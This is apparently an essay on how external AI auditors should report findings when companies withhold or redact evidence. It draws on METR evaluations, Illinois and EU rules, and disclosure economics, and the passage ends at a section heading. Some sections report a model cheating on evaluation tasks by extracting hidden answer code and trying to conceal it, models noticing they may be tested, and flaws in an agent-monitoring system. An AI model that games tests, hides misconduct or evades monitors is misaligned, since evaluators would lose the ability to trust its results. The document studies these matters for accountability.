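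The auditor must state in the report whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe its own methods and the kinds of information it reviewed. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to list what it requested but didn't receive, and they don't specify what it should write if the evidence is insufficient.

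The Act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If auditors take this to include the financial rules on scope limitations, a serious refusal of access would lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. But the Act also requires auditors to describe whether the developer complied, and a disclaimer doesn't do that. State officials could resolve this by confirming that "we could not determine whether the developer complied, because it withheld the following records" is an acceptable answer.

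In Illinois, the developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The copies it must send to the state's emergency agency and attorney general are also redacted. Brundage and colleagues would give some regulators the full report. An auditor can reduce the risk that a description of missing evidence is redacted by leaving out sensitive details. For example, it would be hard to justify redacting "The developer withheld test results for two of its five models" as a trade secret.

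### The EU code: duties for the developer

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out safety and security commitments for developers of the most capable models. Signing it is voluntary. Developers can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive evidence that they do.

Signatories to the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer can skip this assessment if someone has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer can therefore follow the code and still have no outside evaluation, so readers should check which exception the developer used.

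How much access evaluators should get is open to interpretation. The Future of Life Institute gives activations, gradients and chains of thought as examples of adequate access. Charnock and colleagues think a developer can meet the minimum with AL1, which includes chains of thought but not activations or gradients. They base this on best practice as of January 2026, and warn that following it may not be enough to comply.

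The code's introduction gives some support to a stricter reading. It states that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues equate the state of the art with AL2, so an evaluator with only AL1 access could ask the developer to explain why queries alone are enough to rule out the risk.

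The code is more definite about time. Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator who gets five can compare that with a published figure.

The code places its duties on the developer, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that it imposes no direct obligations on outside assurance providers. If a developer refuses an evaluator access, the evaluator therefore has no duty under the code to disclose the refusal, and a confidentiality agreement might forbid it. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for these models, is better placed to notice some gaps because signatories must give it an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five working days of confirming it. But a framework describes what a company plans to do,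 so the AI Office would need other evidence to learn what happened.

Someone inside the company may have seen evidence that an outside auditor couldn't. The code requires signatories to assign someone to check how they manage risk and report the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues suggest an internal audit team, which reports to the board and is supposed to have unrestricted access to company information. If a company won't show an outside auditor its security logs, the auditor could ask for the internal auditors' report on them and interview the people who wrote it. That would be better evidence than a manager's statement, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance by themselves. The outside auditor should report that it relied on the internal auditors' work and didn't see the logs.

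The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of very large online platforms and search engines to explain in their report the circumstances and reasons if they can't examine part of what the law requires them to audit, or can't reach an opinion. Neither the Illinois audit provisions nor the EU code requires this of AI auditors. A shop's customer-service assistant would normally fall outside all three sets of rules, because the shop neither develops a frontier model nor runs a very large platform. Its auditor would need a contract that grants access to the necessary evidence and permission to publish any refusal.

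## How have outside evaluators worded findings under restricted access?

Most AI laws and codes let evaluators decide how to report missing evidence, so published evaluations are the best guide to current practice. METR has worked under many different terms. It lists 12 evaluations in partnership with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, and three without any company's involvement.

### Findings that depend on a company's word

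In August 2025, METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, but the finding was conditional on OpenAI's statements about the model and its development being true. METR tested the model and also relied on these statements, which made up an "assurance checklist". An outsider who can only query a model can't tell, for example, whether the developer trained it on the test tasks or trained it to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Either would make good test results much weaker evidence.

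Lucas Sato of METR later said that the published report left out further details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions. But readers knew only that METR's finding had conditions, not exactly what they were. The exact wording matters because an assurance such as "We did not train the model on METR's tasks" leaves open whether the developer trained it on very similar ones.

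A year later, METR relied even more heavily on company information in some evaluations. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, which it had 10 business days to run, half the time the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

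METR (2026) wrote of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that it can fully automate AI research and development. An intelligence analyst following ICD 203 would have used two sentences, because "uncertain" describes METR's confidence and "unlikely" describes a likelihood. Otherwise, the summary limits its findings well. METR dated its observations to September 23, described them as based on access through an interface "and some information provided by Anthropic", and directed readers to a later assessment based on far more internal information. It also said that it judged the model a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers because of a strong result on one AI research task, together with the questionnaire and interview. METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text before METR signed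 off on it.

### An unsupported conclusion can still be true

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this argument and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

METR objected most to Anthropic's use of a staff survey about the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

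METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is reasonable evidence for a model in public use, because many people could have noticed such automation and had good reason to publicise it. It would be much weaker evidence for a model that only the company's staff could use.

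METR gave separate opinions of Anthropic's argument and of the risk itself. Without the second, a reader might have concluded from METR's criticism that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. METR added that it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely on the report alone. It could disagree without thinking the risk was high, because an auditor who finds the evidence for "very low" unconvincing falls back on whatever estimate seemed reasonable beforehand, and that estimate could still be low.

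METR published two versions of this review. The first assessed the report as METR originally received it, and the second anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommended the first to readers. If it had published only the second, Anthropic could have fixed the problems and appeared never to have had them.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also discloses, unusually, that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. According to the review, Anthropic's case relied substantially on this evidence, which included the survey, internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. By contrast, for its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance.

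Even a count of redactions can help readers. When METR reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, its copy included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Readers could tell from the count that there were few cuts, although a single passage can be crucial.

### One report in two versions

Redaction more clearly changed what readers would believe in the case of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

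These statements roughly indicate the probability Anthropic had in mind. If the estimate was more likely too high than too low, the true figure had less than a 50% chance of being above it. The chance that the true figure was above two was lower still, but Anthropic didn't consider it negligible. A reader of the public version would have thought it was close to zero. A government that planned to act once the speed-up reached two would have had reason to start preparing if it had read the private version, but not if it had read only the public one.

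Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have conveyed most of this without publishing its estimate by writing "probably not yet by a factor of 2".

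METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. It disagreed about whether the models had reached Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it "plausible" that they had. As in February, METR stated its view of the risk separately from its view of Anthropic's account.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed, for METR, how Anthropic's Risk Report treats misalignment, meaning the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based "solely" on the internal version of the report. Readers can tell from this wording that the reviewers could judge Anthropic's argument but could not check the facts behind it.

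Anthropic also published a review that a Claude model wrote in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model wrote that part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when the company could have published an abstract description. The model began by acknowledging that it was a Claude model assessing Anthropic's account of Claude models. This conflict of interest makes any praise in the review nearly worthless, but it undermines the criticisms less, and Anthropic called them fair.

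### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best example of an evaluator that saw a great deal but could publish only some of it. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Over eleven weeks, it examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measures, and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. These dates mattered because a model can speed up a company's research months before its release, or without ever being released.

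METR described its access to internal data as "unprecedented", although it did not request or receive the chance to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

Its main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of METR's team held this view, but not all of them. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures:

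| Question | METR's answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models, compared with the earlier period? | About 2 times as fast | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| How fast are Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index growing? | 1.9 times as fast | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; other methods give 1.1 to 2.9 |
| What is the growth figure if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times | Two possible explanations for the lower figure |
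| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | A guess, with substantial uncertainty |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. The estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how difficult the benchmark tasks are assumed to be. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone therefore can't establish that progress has doubled, and METR's conclusion depended partly on other evidence, much of which it couldn't publish.

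The lower figure of 1.4 can also be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without it, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate, assuming the causes add up. METR was more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration.

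METR also reported informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR called this very loose evidence. Someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

### What METR could not publish

Because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items METR saw but couldn't describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR said that the table, together with notes elsewhere in the report, covered every redaction important to its conclusions, but warned that it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

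Readers can use the table to see which conclusions they are least able to check. METR found no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised this finding and wrote that a naive extrapolation put AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away. A serious bottleneck would make that forecast much less plausible, and the details of bottlenecks were among the evidence METR couldn't publish.

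METR also disclosed that it had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. A financial auditor would treat this as a restriction that management imposed after the audit had begun. Without METR's disclosure, outsiders would not have known that the check had been planned.

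The terms METR set out on October 14, 2026, in its approach to risk assessment allow it to tell readers whether a company used its right to redact and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Without the first disclosure, readers couldn't tell a complete report from a heavily cut one. The second matters more because a company might redact fifty trivial details or one decisive measurement.

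Readers can't tell from the statement whether the redacted evidence raised or lowered METR's estimate of "about twice". An evaluator could add a sentence such as "The redacted evidence raised our estimate", but a company might object that even this would help its competitors.

A statement that a company redacted nothing can also be less reassuring than it seems. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic made no redactions to their review, and that they made only minor changes after its feedback and none to their conclusions. But Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review, in which case the statement would not have been published. Reviews published under such terms therefore can't show how often companies object to what evaluators find. A company has less power to bias the published record in this way if it can redact evidence but can't suppress the conclusion.

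### When evaluators decline to conclude

METR sometimes gives a partial answer and states what it couldn't determine. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find the limit of the model's abilities. METR (2026) reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" them and would need more hard tasks to do so. The model had solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so the results were better evidence of its abilities than of its limits.

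METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the general trend in AI capabilities, a little extra information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make, such as choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR reported the missing upper limit alongside this judgment, making clear that its tests hadn't settled the matter.

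METR had a different problem later that month with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the result depended almost entirely on how it counted these runs:

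| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR reported all three figures and stated that none was a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, so it could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and mentioned the cheating in a footnote. OpenAI had given METR the model's raw chain of thought and a version of the model without safeguards, so withholding didn't cause the measurement to fail. An evaluator can have good access and still lack the evidence for a particular conclusion because its test didn't work.

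METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the failed measurement left it more dependent on the company.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misconduct, including attempts to conceal it. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. This inference is weaker than METR's conclusion about capabilities, because clumsy misconduct is easier to catch than careful misconduct. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research later found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used on and before July 21 to monitor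 its internal agents. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. It called this possibility "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

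Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card, Apollo's preliminary tests found no flagrant misalignment, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. This resembles an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, although the obstacles were the model's behavior and a lack of time, not a refusal by the company.

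Apollo declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after a few days of inconclusive tests. It could truthfully have written, "We found no evidence of serious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6," but Anthropic could then have quoted that sentence as an independent endorsement. Declining made it harder for anyone to treat the tests as a sign of safety.

### Published evidence or trusted judgment?

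Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, even when the conclusion is carefully worded. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity in September 2026, argues that evaluators should rely on this trust as little as possible. Because companies' claims about risk are still too vague to verify, Cotra thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could form their own views on difficult scientific questions.

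Cotra expects several benefits from this. Companies could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which they struggle to do privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from rapid progress than company employees, could help set standards. Publication would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

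In October, Anthropic argued for relying more on evaluators because security and commercial secrecy prevent it from publishing everything relevant to safety. It proposed giving evaluators deep access and having them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". It wants them to have expertise in assessing frontier models, hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on that company financially or operationally.

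The two positions overlap because Anthropic expects evaluators to publish some evidence and Cotra accepts that they can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts its researchers gave to AI agents. It is harder to decide what to do about evidence that competent people could interpret differently.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in the November assessment had "multiple plausible interpretations". Its team didn't fully agree on the main estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Another honest, expert evaluator could therefore have published a noticeably different figure from the same evidence. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators don't solve this problem, which strengthens Cotra's case for letting more people examine the evidence.

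However, one of the benefits Cotra describes becomes a drawback when the evidence concerns acceleration. Competitors can copy the way a company monitors its agents if it publishes its methods, but they can also copy anything it publishes about what makes its research faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, used this argument to defend the November redactions, while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check. Cotra's argument is therefore most persuasive for evidence about safeguards and incidents, and Anthropic's for evidence about how to build more capable models.

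Trust in an evaluator also depends on its incentives. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on companies for access, and it acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Readers can't rule out that such pressures softened METR's conclusions. But while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published its finding that the company's public report understated the acceleration.

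## Should withholding count against the company?

When Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, METR lost the evidence it would have used to judge that division. That loss lowers confidence in the audit whatever the company's reason. A reader who also concludes that the division would have looked bad, and so thinks a problem is more likely, needs an argument about why the company withheld the evidence.

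If a shop refuses to show an auditor its AI assistant's refund records, the auditor should report lower confidence in any claim about refunds. Whether the refusal is also evidence of improper refunds depends on how often shops with clean records refuse.

### Why silence could signal the worst

The argument for assuming the worst comes from economics, where it is usually called "unravelling". Suppose five companies have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each can publish its score for free, customers can check it, and customers know that every company has a score.

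1. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each company has the average score, 50. The companies with 90 and 70 do better by publishing.
2. The average of the three silent companies is now 30, so the company with 50 publishes.
3. The average of the last two is 20, so the company with 30 publishes.
4. Only the company with 10 is left, and customers can work out its score from its silence.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that a seller's best choice is to disclose everything, even if it is the only seller and customers have never dealt with it before. This is because customers expect the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a rational customer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at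 least three". By the same reasoning, the customer takes "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

An auditor can apply this rule to vague statements as well as to silence. An auditor who followed Grossman's reasoning would have taken Anthropic's public statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research to mean that the speedup was just below double, which was Anthropic's private estimate.

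In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result and suggested that it could apply to a regulated company trying to persuade its regulator. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The buyer can do this only if they can tell that something is missing, which is one more reason for an auditor to get a complete list of a company's tests and runs.

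Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Suppose an auditor has time to read only 10 of a company's 50 test reports, and the company picks 10 with scores from 92 to 99. The auditor should assume that the other 40 scores are 92 or lower, but can't tell how much lower. The company hasn't refused anything, so the auditor can report only that the company chose which test reports to provide.

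### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling depends on disclosure being free. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a small cost stops it partway. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the condition for the score T at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, when publishing costs c:

T − c = the average score of companies below T

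If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, companies below the cut-off T average T/2, so T = 2c, where c is the harm to a company from publishing, measured in points. If publishing harms a company as much as losing 10 points would, companies with scores above 20 publish and the rest, which average 10, stay silent. If the harm is 30 points, the cut-off rises to 60 and the silent companies average 30. At 50 points or more, no company publishes, so customers can't learn anything about a company's score from its silence.

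When publishing information would hurt a company, it is often because competitors could use it. According to Smith, a company gladly publishes good news that would discourage competitors but may withhold good news that would encourage them. Evidence that a new training method works very well would encourage competitors, so an AI company's silence about its training methods is weak evidence of a problem. A shop has much less to lose by publishing a good result on a refund test, so its silence is more suspicious.

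Unravelling also fails if the company might not have the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their company's future earnings. In the explanation in Smith's notes, some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. If 20% of companies never ran the safety test, and scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, tested companies with scores below about 31 do best to stay silent. Customers assume that a silent company would score about 31, which is lower than most untested companies would score and higher than the score of every company hiding a result.

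Smith thinks cost is the more likely explanation for withholding when managers clearly have the information, as when companies redact contracts that they have to file with the SEC. Dye's explanation fits cases where outsiders can't tell whether results exist yet, such as drug trials. Both situations occur in AI audits. A company certainly has its model's weights, so a refusal to share them probably reflects some cost. But it may never have tested for a particular rare behaviour. An auditor can often find out whether it did by asking in writing if a record exists, because a company may be unwilling to lie about a record even if it would withhold it.

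Some good organisations withhold information because they can rely on their reputation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites a study of business schools in which the top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In another study, the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, but those rated slightly lower did, to stand out from worse ones. A well-known AI company might also rely on its reputation. That is a weaker excuse for an AI company, because customers have few ways to check a model for hidden behaviours, while they can often judge a restaurant or a business school in other ways.

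### How people react to silence

Even where the conditions for unravelling hold, customers may not be suspicious enough for it to happen. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment where senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

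How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. In the example of the five companies, suppose customers assume a silent company would score 30. The company that would score 10 then gains 20 points of undeserved credit by staying silent, and the company that would score 30 has no reason to publish.

A laboratory game is much simpler than an audit, and professional buyers may be more suspicious than the participants were. But readers of audits are unlikely to get the feedback that helped in the experiment, since they may never find out what a company withheld. The auditor should therefore explain what each refusal could mean and how much it changes the estimate, rather than list the missing items and leave readers to interpret them.

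### How much a refusal should change the estimate

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious defect, and that companies with defective systems would withhold a certain artifact 90% of the time. If companies with sound systems would withhold it 60% of the time, the chance of a defect after a refusal is:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.27

If sound companies would withhold it only 10% of the time, the same refusal is far more damaging:

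(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.69

The table also shows what the auditor can infer when the company does hand over the artifact, before reading it.

| Share of sound companies that withhold | Chance of a defect if the company withholds | Chance of a defect if the company provides it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 0% | 100% | 2% |

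In the bottom row, every sound company discloses, so any company that withholds must have a defect, as in complete unravelling. In the top row, sound and defective companies withhold equally often, so the auditor learns nothing about the system from a refusal. The auditor still lacks the artifact, and confidence should be low in both rows if no other evidence bears on the defect.

How much a refusal should count against a company depends on what companies normally share, which changes over time. In early 2024, withholding chains of thought from an evaluator was normal. Several leading developers have since shared theirs with METR, so a company that refused a similar evaluator now would need to justify it more. Withholding weights should count for less, because companies still rarely give them to outsiders.

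An auditor can also make a refusal more informative by offering safer ways to share the artifact. Suppose 60% of sound companies would refuse to send their logs to an auditor, mostly for fear of leaks, but only 10% would refuse to let the auditor read them on the company's premises. If defective companies refuse both requests 90% of the time, a company that refuses the first request has a 27% chance of a defect, and one that also refuses the second has a 69% chance. The auditor should therefore report which protections the company turned down.

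Several refusals may be weaker evidence of a defect than they seem. If a company withholds two artifacts and the refusals are independent, with the same 90% and 60% rates, the chance of a defect rises from 20% to 36%. But if a company lawyer refuses everything as a policy, the second refusal adds no evidence, and the chance stays at 27%, where it was after the first.

These percentages are invented, and an auditor will usually have to guess the real ones. The guess for sound companies matters most. It is easy to get wrong because an auditor who distrusts a company will tend to assume that a sound company would have cooperated. US analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq's weapons. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing down, before making any requests, how often a sound company would probably refuse each one. If the report includes those guesses, readers who disagree can substitute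 their own.

### When courts assume the worst

In law, an adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence was unfavourable. Courts and arbitrators may draw one in limited circumstances, and the intent they require depends on what happened to the evidence.

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable care, and the records can't be restored or replaced. Since 2015, a judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to that party, or let a jury presume it, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them, so gross negligence isn't enough. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order milder remedies that go no further than necessary to repair the harm.

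The requirement of intent matches the calculation above. Careless people lose helpful records about as often as harmful ones, so an accidental loss corresponds to the top row of the table. But people rarely destroy helpful records on purpose.

If the evidence still exists and a party disobeys a court order to produce it, a federal judge can treat the disputed facts as established. The text of the rule doesn't require an intent to hide anything. Many international arbitration tribunals follow or consult the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which don't require bad intent either. Under these rules, a tribunal may infer that a document is adverse to a party that fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce it after an order, or after a request the party didn't object to in time. But the tribunal may excuse a party for compelling reasons of commercial or technical confidentiality,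 or arrange for confidential handling instead.

An AI auditor normally has no power to order disclosure, and a company that keeps an artifact out of the agreed scope hasn't broken a duty. The arbitration rules are still a good model. Before suggesting that a withheld artifact is unfavourable, the auditor should have asked for it specifically, confirmed that the company has it, offered reasonable protection, and given the company a chance to explain. The report should include the explanation. "The company withheld its refund logs, citing customers' privacy, and declined to provide a version without names" gives readers much better grounds for suspicion than "the company withheld its refund logs".

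The law sometimes forbids counting silence against someone, even where the inference might be accurate. In a US criminal trial, the jury may not treat a defendant's decision not to testify as evidence of guilt. Companies facing an AI audit don't have the right that this rule protects, but the rule shows that accuracy isn't the only consideration in choosing how to treat missing evidence. Such rules also affect what people do before the evidence goes missing.

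### What a penalty would encourage

If auditors gave a failing grade to any claim for which the company withheld evidence, a company that expected its evidence to earn a better grade would have a strong reason to provide it. This could restart unravelling where customers are too trusting for it to happen by itself.

The penalty would also fall on sound companies that would be harmed by revealing their secrets. They could accept the failing grade, disclose the secret, or refuse the audit. Most outside evaluations are still voluntary, and refusing is attractive if customers hardly notice that no audit took place. A company could also choose a more lenient evaluator. Harsh grading is therefore safer where companies can't avoid an audit, as with the SEC's audit requirements for financial accounts and, from 2028, the annual audits in Illinois. Even there, the penalty needs an exception for companies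 with good reasons to withhold, or the auditor would report problems that don't exist.

A more serious danger is that companies might stop creating records. Polinsky and Shavell, two legal scholars writing about product risks, note a concern that disclosure requirements and liability for non-disclosure reduce companies' incentive to acquire information. Suppose customers value a product at 100 if it passes a safety test, 0 if it fails, and 50 if they think nobody has tested it, and half of all products would pass. A company that can hide a bad result expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 from testing, compared with 50 from not testing. If it has to publish every result, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 from testing, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

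Burying bad results is a poor reason to test, and customers would become suspicious once they realised companies did it. But this example leaves out that a company can at least fix a defect it knows about. In an AI company, the records at risk might include candid risk assessments, saved chains of thought, and results of tests for rare but alarming behaviour.

Lowering confidence gives a company less incentive to avoid saving records than an adverse inference does. An auditor learns as little from a chain of thought the company withheld as from one it never saved, so confidence should fall equally in both cases. If only withholding carries an extra penalty, a company can escape it by not saving the chain of thought. The auditor can prevent this by agreeing with the company at the start on which records it will keep and which tests it will run. A missing record from that list would then count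 against the company as much as a withheld one, unless the company could show that it lost the record by accident.

A company with a good reason for secrecy may be able to reassure customers with a warranty instead. Grossman points out that a seller who can't prove a product's quality can offer a warranty against a failure that customers can easily observe. A seller who offers less than a full warranty then looks suspicious, because a full one costs little if the product rarely fails. For example, a shop's AI supplier could keep its prompts and weights secret but promise to repay every refund that its assistant wrongly approved. Refusing to make that promise would be harder to excuse than refusing to share the weights, since the promise reveals no secrets.

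Grossman assumes that the customer can't affect how often the product fails, but a shop that no longer bears the losses might stop watching for fraud. A warranty also works only if the supplier can pay. It is a reasonable substitute for evidence about refunds, but a poor one for evidence about catastrophic risks, where the damage could far exceed the company's assets.

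## What would graded conclusions look like for one system?

Suppose an insurer hires an auditor to assess an AI agent that handles claims. The example is invented, and its grades don't follow an adopted standard. Another careful auditor could grade some of the conclusions differently.

The agent reads a customer's documents, checks the policy, searches other customers' records for signs of fraud, and decides how much to pay. It can pay up to £10,000 by itself. A member of staff has to approve anything larger, and the payment system, which is ordinary software, rejects any larger transfer that lacks an approval code. The insurer rents the underlying model from an AI developer. In March the agent handled 40,000 cases, and 600 of them ended in a payment above £10,000. ("Case" here means a customer's insurance claim, and "claim" means a statement about the agent that the auditor assesses.)

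The invented insurer combines two approaches similar to those real insurers use. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes an Australian system of seven AI agents that handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for spoiled food. One agent writes a summary, which a person uses to make every payment decision. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025.

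### The claims, the evidence and the grades

The insurer makes four claims:

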